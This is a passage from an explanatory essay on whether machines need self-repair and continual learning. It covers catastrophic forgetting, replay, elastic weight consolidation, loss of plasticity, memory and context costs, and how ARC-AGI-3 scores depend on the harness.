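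Robots can adapt to damage by changing how they move, without repairing their hardware. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits that a program had found in simulation. When the robot had a broken or missing leg, it tried a promising gait, measured how well it worked, and used the result to choose the next one to try. It usually found a good way to walk in under two minutes, without first diagnosing the damage. This is close to Minsky's accumulation, because the robot already had several ways to do the same thing before it was damaged.

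Despite its name, the BioLogicalNeuron layer is software. It tracks how active the artificial neurons are during training, much as calcium levels reflect activity in real ones. When the network becomes unstable, the layer weakens overactive connections, strengthens useful ones and removes weak ones. *Lessons from the Human Brain* reports that this improved both stability and accuracy on several kinds of data. The paper describes a network that "heals itself", but the layer only adjusts numbers and would fail if the chip running it failed.

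Together, these projects show that machines can detect damage and recover lost functions by themselves. None of the machines rebuilds broken parts, so each would eventually run out of working ones.

### What remains when people do the repairs

Human-level cognition does not by definition require self-repair, because no test of mental ability could show whether a machine had repaired its own chip or a technician had replaced it.

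Self-repairing hardware does not seem necessary in practice either. Engineers have trained and run all the leading language models on hardware that people maintain. These models do not yet match people at everything, so they aren't full counterexamples. But a model can forget a client's preferences overnight even when its chips work properly, so a defender of the requirement would have to explain how self-repair would close the remaining gap.

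The best reply to this argument is that the system should include more than the model. Automated software handled all but three of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's run without significant help from staff. If self-repair means restoring lost functions without outside help, the cluster as a whole was already doing much of it. If the technicians also count as part of the system, every well-run data centre repairs itself completely. But then the requirement is easy to meet, and engineers learn nothing from it about how to build the model. The model also takes no part in these repairs, and it could answer questions just as well if people made them all by hand.

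Minsky's point about brain cells would apply to a machine with Hinton's "mortal" hardware, because a replacement chip would lack what the old one had learned. But people could still maintain the machine, as surgeons and dentists maintain human bodies.

Self-repair may still be necessary for independence, though spare parts can keep a machine running for a long time. Suppose a computer on an unattended thirty-year voyage needs one working chip, and each chip fails about once every six years, the rate of interruptions per chip in the Llama 3 training run. This rate is pessimistic, because many of those interruptions came from software or other parts. The original chip would have less than a 1% chance of lasting the voyage. With eleven spares, the computer would have about a 99% chance of completing it, assuming that spares do not age in storage, failures are independent, and the mechanism for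 switching chips always works.

Those assumptions might not hold in space, where radiation can damage a whole stock of spares at once. A longer voyage would also need more spares, and a machine that had to run indefinitely without people would eventually use up any fixed supply and have to make its own parts. To make chips like today's, it would have to bring a factory and everything the factory needs.

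## Why neural networks forget, and how they can keep learning after training

A network can lose abilities even when its chips work perfectly. Training it on new material changes its weights, which may erase what it learned earlier. This catastrophic forgetting is one of the main reasons developers freeze a model before releasing it. When they want to add a lot of new data, they usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024).

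### Forgetting in a network with two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, the network should output 1 when the input is (1, 1). Suppose both weights start at zero. Both inputs are 1, so the training rule raises the weights equally until they add up to 1, which happens at (0.5, 0.5).

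In task B, the network should output 0 when the input is (1, 0), but it now outputs 0.5. The second input is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the output, and the training rule changes only w₁, which falls from 0.5 to 0. With weights of (0, 0.5), the network does task B perfectly, but its output for task A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

This loss was avoidable, because weights of (0, 1) give the right answer to both tasks. But the error on task B carries no information about task A, so nothing steered training towards weights that suited both. Large networks forget for the same reason, except that their tasks share billions of weights. If task A had used only the second input, training on task B would not have harmed it.

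The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989 and called it "catastrophic interference". They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the first sums. According to *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference*, people also confuse old and new material, but severe forgetting of old information is rare. The paper compares forgetting in networks to retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury.

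### Replaying old examples

The simplest remedy is replay, in which the program keeps some old examples and continues to train on them alongside the new ones. Suppose it returns to the example from task A after training on task B. With weights of (0, 0.5), the output for task A is 0.5 too low, so the rule raises both weights by 0.25, to (0.25, 0.75). Training on task B then brings w₁ back to 0 but leaves w₂ at 0.75. The next two rounds end at (0, 0.875) and (0, 0.9375). Each round halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (0, 1).

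In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does something similar. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and then replays it to the neocortex. The neocortex learns slowly, mixing the new memory with older ones so that it can absorb the experience without overwriting them. This would explain why a brain needs both a fast memory and a slow one.

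In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) objected that replay's store of old examples would have to grow with the number of tasks. Many researchers therefore looked for methods that needed few old examples or none. In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023) surveyed papers from four major machine-learning conferences and found that such memory-constrained settings dominated the field.

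Companies that still have their training data do not face this constraint, and replay works well for them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Ibrahim and others tested on language models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. Developers temporarily raise the step size again and mix a small share of the old text into the new. The models learned the new text and became almost no worse on the old. A model that learned from its users would be harder to train this way, because many users would not want a company to keep their conversations for replay.

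### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, developed a method that does not store old examples. They called it elastic weight consolidation. After the network has learned task A, the program estimates how important each weight is to that task. During training on task B, it then adds a penalty for moving the important weights:

total = error on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢᴬ)²

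The sum runs over all the weights, where wᵢᴬ is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like springs that pull the weights back towards their old values, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

In the two-weight network, both weights are equally important to task A, so F is 1 for each. If the penalty has strength λ = 1 and the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target, the program minimises:

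½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The lowest point is at (0.25, 0.5), where the output is 0.75 for task A and 0.25 for task B, so both are wrong by 0.25. A stronger penalty would only shift the error from task A to task B. At λ = 9, task A is wrong by 0.05 and task B by 0.45.

The method misses (0, 1) because it rates each weight separately. Task A only needs the two weights to add up to 1, so a rise in w₂ could make up for a fall in w₁. The method would find (0, 1) if it used a table with an importance value for every pair of weights, but for a model with 7 billion weights, that table would have about 49 billion billion entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore kept only the table's diagonal, which has one value per weight.

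Another family of methods restricts the directions in which the weights can move. In the example, lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount leaves the output for task A unchanged. A program that allowed only such changes would move from (0.5, 0.5) straight to (0, 1). But it would have to store which directions were safe, and each new task would leave fewer of them.

| Training | Final weights | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
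|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, then B with elastic weight consolidation (λ = 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A, then B with replay of A | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A, then B in safe directions only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Real networks have many more weights than they need for a single task, so a good solution to the new task often lies close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose a new way of scrambling the pixels and applied it to every image. An unprotected network soon forgot the earlier tasks. A network that protected every weight equally remembered the first task better but could not learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks and its error rate rose only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues repeated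 the digit experiment in 2025 and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes new learning slightly worse.

In a harder test, one network trained on ten Atari video games in turn, sometimes returning to a game it had played before. Human-level play counted as 1 point per game, for a maximum of 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With the penalty, it learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. It also had help from replaying recent experiences of each game and from a small number of weights reserved for each game.

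The researchers also found that the importance estimates were too low for some weights. When they changed weights in ways that the estimates implied would have no effect, the network played worse.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the idea from research on the brain. When a mouse learns a new skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way for months, even while it learns other things. If experimenters selectively reverse this growth, the mouse loses the skill. The brain therefore seems to protect some of what it has learned by making those connections harder to change.

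### When a network can no longer learn

A network that avoids forgetting may still gradually get worse at learning new things. Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta call this loss of plasticity. They tested for it by giving networks long series of equally difficult tasks, so that worse results on later tasks would mean the network itself had changed.

Their main test used photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled classes. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 images it had not seen. It kept its weights for the next task, except those in its final layer, which the researchers reset.

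On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, the best were only slightly more accurate than a linear network, which has the same simple form as the one with two weights, and some were less accurate. This happened with a wide range of designs and settings.

A second test separated loss of plasticity from forgetting more directly. A network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on all the earlier classes, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. After each addition, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes. At 100 classes, the original network was 5% less accurate than the new one.

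They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot learned to walk at the first friction level, then did worse after almost every change. Even when the friction stayed the same, its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced any output. If a unit outputs nothing for every input, small changes to its incoming weights do not affect the error, so the training rule never changes them and the unit stays dormant. Other units had become too similar to one another to be useful separately, and the weights had often grown very large.

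Dohare and colleagues corrected this with a small change to the usual training procedure, which they call continual backpropagation:

1. The program keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the units it feeds.
2. Every so often, it picks the unit that contributes least and gives it new random incoming weights.
3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not disturb what the network can already do.
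4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, so that the unit has time to become useful.

Very few replacements are needed. In the test with 100 classes, the program replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A simpler method that keeps all the weights small also helped in many cases.

These networks were tiny compared with language models, and Dohare and colleagues say a systematic study of language models would have been too expensive. So it remains unclear how much plasticity a large model would lose over years of use. But the results do show that neither the loss of plasticity nor its remedy requires living tissue, since both occurred in ordinary software.

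### Teaching new facts to a language model

Language models also forget. Hou and colleagues describe several studies in which models lost some of their general knowledge, reasoning or reading comprehension as developers trained them on successive sets of instructions. One study found that models also became worse at following instructions and less safe. Another found that part of the loss was only apparent, since the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task. Leaving the lower layers unchanged prevented most of this apparent loss.

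A language model also learns surprisingly little from being trained on a single text. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compared this with a student who has to rewrite lecture notes in her own words before she can remember them. They trained a model to write its own study material, which they call a self-edit:

1. The model reads a short factual passage.
2. It writes a list of things that follow from the passage.
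3. A program updates a copy of the model by training it on this list.
4. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
5. The program trains the original model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

The model had 7 billion weights. Before training on the passages, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on a passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of practice at writing them, to 47.0%. This was slightly better than the 46.3% it scored with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When it was trained on 200 passages at once, it scored 43.8%.

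But this model still forgot, and its answers about earlier passages slowly got worse as it learned new ones. It is also slow to train, because testing each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each training round used 50 passages with five self-edits each, so a round takes two or three hours if the tests run one at a time. Every passage also needed a set of questions with known answers. The new employee described earlier has no such test to check whether she has learned the right lesson from a client's complaint.

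*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a 2025 paper by Jessy Lin and colleagues, reduces forgetting by storing new facts separately from old ones. The model has a large table of memory slots, and each piece of text activates only a few of them. To learn a new fact, the model changes only the slots that the fact activates much more than ordinary text does. In effect, the two tasks in the earlier example would use different weights.

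Lin and colleagues taught models new facts, then tested them on separate general-knowledge questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights. With sparse memory fine-tuning, scores fell by only 11%, and the model learned just as many of the new facts.

### Learning from the model's own answers

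How much a model forgets also depends on who wrote the answers it trains on. In ordinary fine-tuning, it learns to imitate answers written by people or by another model. In on-policy training, it writes the answers itself, and a program rewards the good ones or corrects the bad ones. Hou and colleagues report that on-policy methods are clearly better at limiting forgetting.

A likely explanation is that many sets of weights can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the model's original weights. Suppose a company wants a model to sort invoices by the company's codes, and trains it on examples written by an accountant with an unusual style. The model will learn both the codes and the style, which may change how it writes everything else. If the model instead writes its own answers and is rewarded only for correct codes, training puts much less pressure on its style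 to change.

Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found evidence for this in *RL's Razor* (2025). They compared imitation with reinforcement learning on tasks where both methods performed similarly. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers.

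Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and many jobs don't have one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and others, avoids this problem by using the model as its own teacher. One copy has an expert's worked example in its context window, while another has only the question and writes an answer. Training then adjusts the second copy so that its probability for each word moves closer to the first copy's. After enough training, the model no longer needs the example.

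In experiments with this method, a single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method turns in-context learning into a lasting change in the weights. But it can teach the model only what it can already do when shown an example, so it would not help with a task that the model fails even after seeing an expert do it.

### Weights that change at different speeds

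All the methods so far keep the usual design of a language model and change how developers train it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the design. It points out that the parts of a standard model learn at two extreme speeds. The attention layers respond to every new word but keep nothing afterwards, while the layers that hold most of the model's knowledge never change after training.

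Their system, Hope, adds speeds in between by replacing each fixed block of stored knowledge with several blocks that update on different schedules. One might change after every few hundred words and another after many thousands. Each block collects corrections and applies them all at once when its next update is due.

The fast blocks adapt quickly and soon lose what they learn, while the slow ones change rarely and preserve older knowledge. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still have it. The slow blocks can also help restore it, because their training influences the fast blocks' starting values. A second part of Hope controls how it learns by adjusting what it stores and the size of its updates as it reads.

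This partly resembles the 1995 theory of fast and slow memory. But Behrouz and colleagues imitate only the first stage of human memory formation, in which the brain stabilises a memory soon after an event. They leave out the later stage, in which the brain replays memories during sleep, although they say this stage may be at least as important.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from the first half of 2026, describes one experiment in which the researchers added these blocks to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it on 15 billion more words and word pieces. The model then had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned only from its context lost much of its ability in the first language when the second was added. The version with three speeds of block kept almost all of it.

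The largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights. According to the essay, it did better than standard models of similar size on general language tests but worse at finding a particular detail in a text. The evidence so far comes from models that are small by commercial standards, and the essay is cautious about whether the approach will work in much larger ones.

Running such a model for many users could also be expensive. A company now processes many people's requests together through the same weights. If each user's conversations change the weights, the company has to store a separate version for each person and can no longer process their requests together as efficiently. According to the essay, almost all of Hope's weights may change during a session.

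According to the essay, no leading commercial model could yet learn by changing its weights while in use, and the first applications will probably be cheaper ones, in which a company computes an update once and shares it with many users. A large business might also pay for its own version of a model, regularly trained on the business's documents and messages. Such a model would be harder to check for safety, as Patel warned. Stephanie Chan made the same argument in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

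### Whether researchers worked on the wrong problem

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a May 2026 post in his newsletter Infinite Faculty, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that the field spent too long on forgetting.

He gives several reasons why forgetting may be less serious than it seemed. A network that fails an old task often keeps most of the relevant information in its earlier layers, so retraining the last layers is enough to recover the ability. Most experiments also used small networks that had to learn many tasks. In wider networks, the changes for one task overlap less with those for another, and earlier training on a broad range of data reduces forgetting further.

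Lampinen's best evidence is that developers train language models in several very different stages. If each stage erased most of what the model had learned earlier, the finished model would not work.

This shows that severe forgetting is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about a model that learns on the job. Developers choose the data for each training stage carefully and often take steps to preserve earlier abilities, while an employee has to learn from whatever happens that day. The effect of size is also less settled than Lampinen suggests. Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which larger models forgot more, perhaps because they had more to lose. Lampinen says that scale and broad training have reduced forgetting but not eliminated it.

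He thinks much the same about loss of plasticity, which he says common techniques can reduce. He includes layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made loss of plasticity worse. They may have tested a different form of it, and their networks were much smaller than language models, so the two claims do not necessarily conflict.

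Lampinen considers cumulative learning, in which each thing a person learns makes the next one easier, the more important problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts will pick up a new one faster than a beginner, and the new one may also improve her understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any mathematician, but they still cannot learn a new field as efficiently and reliably as that experience might suggest. Sutskever makes a closely related complaint, that models generalise worse than people.

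In 2022 the computer scientist Christopher Kanan told Quanta Magazine that the biggest open questions were how past learning makes future learning more efficient, and how later learning corrects what came before. Solving catastrophic forgetting would not answer either question. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) criticises the field for relying on tests in which a network learns to recognise one group of categories after another. Methods that do well on such tests may not work elsewhere. The digit experiments with elastic weight consolidation, for example, could not have shown much cumulative learning, because learning to read digits whose pixels are randomly scrambled in one way is little help in reading digits scrambled in another.

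Lampinen sees two ways forward. The first is to combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes about its experiences, looks them up when needed, and later trains on them to move the knowledge into its weights. The main obstacles may be cost and engineering. The second is to remove the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights. The brain has no such boundary, since its connections change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime.

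He does not claim that either is essential. He considers continual learning "not obviously a necessary feature" for achieving any particular goal with AI, because a model might reach new insights in mathematics even if it learned the field much less efficiently than a person. This is reasonable for goals such as proving a theorem, but such a model, like Amodei's Nobel prize winner, would still be worse than people at learning.

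## Whether stored notes and long contexts can replace learning in the weights

A company can avoid the risk of a model forgetting what it has learned by freezing its weights and supplying new knowledge as text. Whether this can replace learning in the weights depends partly on how much computation it takes to process the text again each time, and partly on how well the model uses the text.

### Teaching a model one new word

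Suppose a firm calls an invoice "parked" when the client disputes it, and never sends reminders for parked invoices. A model trained on public text would not have learned this.

The quickest way to teach the model what "parked" means is in-context learning. An employee types the definition and an example or two into the conversation. When the model later reads "parked", its attention layers compare the word with the earlier text in the context window and draw on the definition. The model leaves parked invoices out of its reminders until the conversation ends.

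With external memory, the model also saves the definition in a file. The next day, software searches the file for notes that resemble the new request and copies the closest matches into the context window. If the employee asks which invoices are parked, the search will probably find the note. But if she asks the model to remind everyone whose payment is a month late, her request barely resembles the note. The search may miss it, and the model would then send a reminder to a client in the middle of a dispute.

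The search can also get worse as the file grows. Hou and colleagues describe how out-of-date and low-quality entries build up and start to dominate the search results. They conclude that a memory system must learn what to remove as well as what to store. If the firm changes its rule and decides to chase parked invoices after 90 days, a file with both the old and new rules may be worse than one with only the new rule.

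*Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) uses external memory to teach a model new categories. A program stores a few randomly chosen, labelled examples of each category, and the model reads them before it classifies a new item. Its weights do not change at this stage, but the researchers had already trained it to learn from examples in its context, so its ability to use the memory came from earlier weight changes.

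A self-revising prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model updates after mistakes and reads before every task, so it doesn't have to search for them. Suppose the model sends a reminder to a client who has disputed half of an invoice. A program shows the model a record of the mistake and prompts it to identify what went wrong. The model then adds an instruction to check for disputes before sending any reminder and to treat a partly disputed invoice as parked. It will read that instruction tomorrow even if nobody mentions parking.

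The developer can also retrain the model every few months on new documents. This puts the firm's definition of "parked" in the weights, where it takes up no room in the context window. But the firm has to wait for the next retraining, and another firm may call an invoice "parked" when it needs a manager's signature. A model that served both firms would still need notes, or each firm would need its own version. Periodic retraining still changes the weights, so it replaces only learning during use. A program could instead write each fact into the weights as it came up. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test of whether the model retains earlier facts when this is done.

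Notes and prompts cannot convey a lesson that nobody can put into words, as Patel's saxophone example suggested. *Cortex* (2026), which describes a way to move knowledge from the context into the weights, accepts that a model may need another way to learn from experience that cannot be put into usable text.

### The cost of a year's context

The simplest substitute for learning would be to let the model reread a record of everything that had happened at the firm. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an employee takes in and produces 100,000 tokens a working day, a year of 250 working days comes to 25 million tokens, 25 times what fits in a context window of 1 million.

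The amount of work grows faster than the amount of text. In full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so for n tokens:

number of comparisons ≈ n² / 2

A model that compares each token with every earlier one makes about 500 billion comparisons for 1 million tokens and about 312 trillion for 25 million, which is 625 times as many. It repeats these comparisons in every attention layer.

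Caching stores the intermediate results for each token the model has read, so the model only has to compare each new token with the earlier ones instead of reprocessing the whole text. At the end of the year, each new token still requires 25 million comparisons, 25 times as many as at 1 million tokens. But the cache also takes up memory, about 147 kilobytes per token in Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model from Alibaba. If that model could read a whole year of text, the cache would take up 3.7 terabytes, enough to fill about 46 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

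Compression replaces old text with something shorter, such as a summary. If the summary is a hundredth of the length, the year's text shrinks to 250,000 tokens and the number of comparisons falls by a factor of 10,000. But whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later. A summary of March may leave out a client's remark that becomes important only in October.

With sparse attention, the model keeps the full text but compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. At 2,000 comparisons per token, the year's text would need 50 billion comparisons, a tenth of what full attention needs for 1 million tokens. But choosing the right 2,000 tokens takes extra computation, and a bad choice can leave out the sentence the model needs.

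Using notes also takes more and more computation if the model reads all of them every time. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) considers a system that adds a lesson to its context after each experience. The notes grow steadily, but the total amount the model reads can grow with the square of the number of lessons. For example, a model that does 20 tasks a day and writes a 200-token lesson after each would have 1 million tokens of notes after 250 days. If it reread all its notes for every task, it would have read about 2.5 billion tokens by then. The paper recommends storing everything but reading only a small part at a time, which again makes the system depend on finding the right note.

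### Eight ways of learning compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares prompts with weight changes, using the same procedure for both. A model goes through several stages, each with its own training examples. After each stage, it can update itself by any method, within a fixed computing budget for each set of tests. The researchers then test it on every stage, including those it has not reached yet.

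They calculate two averages, backward transfer and forward transfer. Backward transfer is the model's final score on an earlier stage minus its score just after learning that stage. If it scored 70% just after learning a stage and 55% at the end, backward transfer for that stage would be −15 points, meaning that the model had forgotten some of what it learned. Forward transfer is the model's score on a stage just before training on it minus the original model's score on that stage. A positive result means that earlier training helped the model with a stage it had not trained on yet.

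The researchers compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Method | What it updates | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | One prompt, which it rewrites and tests | Learned quickly, then lost much of what it had learned |
| ACE | A list of lessons, which it edits bit by bit | Similar to GEPA, but slightly steadier |
| SFT | Weights, by imitating correct answers | Near chance at predicting share prices |
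| SDFT | Weights, while staying close to its previous answers | Best at keeping several skills |
| GRPO | Weights, by rewarding its better answers | Good at learning changed facts, poor when rewards were noisy |
| SDPO | Weights, by preferring its better answers to its worse ones | Good at keeping several skills |
| Cartridges | A small trained cache attached to the frozen model | Stable, but learned few new skills |
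| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily, for each input | Learned very little |

In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each task. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks.

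This result exaggerates the weakness of prompts. GEPA had to use a single prompt throughout and rewrite it at each stage. Any answer in the wrong format scored zero, and the finance task required a number in a box while biology required a letter between two tags. A firm could save the finance prompt and load it for finance questions, which would restore the earlier skill as long as the system recognised which prompt it needed.

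Another test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers tested each method on 50 changed facts per month and on 50 unchanged ones. GEPA did best on changed facts, with a score of 0.24 out of 1 in the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without a drop in its score on unchanged facts.

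Many of the supposed changes were cosmetic edits, such as reformatted names. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged knowledge of the unchanged facts, but neither it nor SFT learned the new ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 in the last month, compared with 0.17 for the original model. GEPA's loss of 0.06 on unchanged facts is only three of 50 questions, which is weak evidence that prompts damage other knowledge.

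In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on the reports for 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. Before training, it was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy on future years climbed to about 62%, while GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting them. GEPA's prompt had filled up with generic advice on financial analysis. But by the end, only one future year was left, with 50 test reports, and random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time.

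Prompts did better in the fourth test, which was closest to office work. An agent had to complete chains of tasks in Gmail in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A list of lessons from ACE raised the success rate of a larger model, with 32 billion weights, from 32.4% to 46.5% on chains of three steps. Training Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0% on three steps, 20.0% on five and 6.7% on ten. The two methods ran on different models, so these figures don't establish which is better. The researchers also kept no separate chains for testing ACE.

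A long context window did not solve the Gmail problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can read 1 million tokens, but it completed only 7% of the three-step chains. DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which can each read 128,000 tokens, completed 30% and 40%. Gemini also did worst on single steps, so it may just have been a weaker model, but if so, its larger window did not make up for that.

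*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these conditions. This fairly describes how a small model did with one evolving prompt, but it is much less certain for notes in general. The paper says that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might give different results.

### Unfamiliar games

The main evidence about stronger models comes from ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives players no instructions. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of possible actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for competitions.

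*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the player needs, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who needs 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%. Later levels count for more.

The baseline is demanding because it comes only from people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model can therefore score below 100% without playing worse than most people.

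*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best official score on the semi-private games was 0.51% when the test opened in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter.

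According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes when it runs with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best score with the Standard harness. On games it solved with both, the adapter runs were 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

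OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also cut the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

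Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of a game as a computer program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games.

| Model and games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
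| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Schema | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Schema score is less reliable than the others because ARC Prize has not verified it, and because Zeng and colleagues replayed any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result. But Sol's weights were the same in all three rows, so they cannot explain the gains.

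The gap between Astra's two scores likewise shows how much a frozen model's performance depends on what it can keep in its context. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move and had only brief notes to go on would also play badly. In this respect, the adapter is closer to the conditions under which people play. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models on equal terms. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two models used different harnesses.

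Better memory is not enough by itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a run from May 2026 in which a harness with memory and code tools scored only 5.2% on the public games. Newer models, whose weights developers had changed through further training, also contributed to the rise to 62.7% on the official test. That training seems to have made the models much better at learning from context, even though their weights were frozen while they did so.

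Models from several companies achieved high scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These models may have used their providers' own context management, since the score listed for Astra is its adapter score.

With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This result is a good counterexample to the claim that a system must change its weights to learn an unfamiliar task quickly.

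Results from ARC Prize's game test are much weaker evidence about a job that lasts for months. A game has fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built symbolic models of the games, but wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was. A player can also finish a game without remembering anything from the previous one, while the new employee needs to remember in June what a client told her in January.

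### Agents that write instructions for themselves

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test of whether models could apply written lessons in new situations. The research company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. It then had to do the task in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

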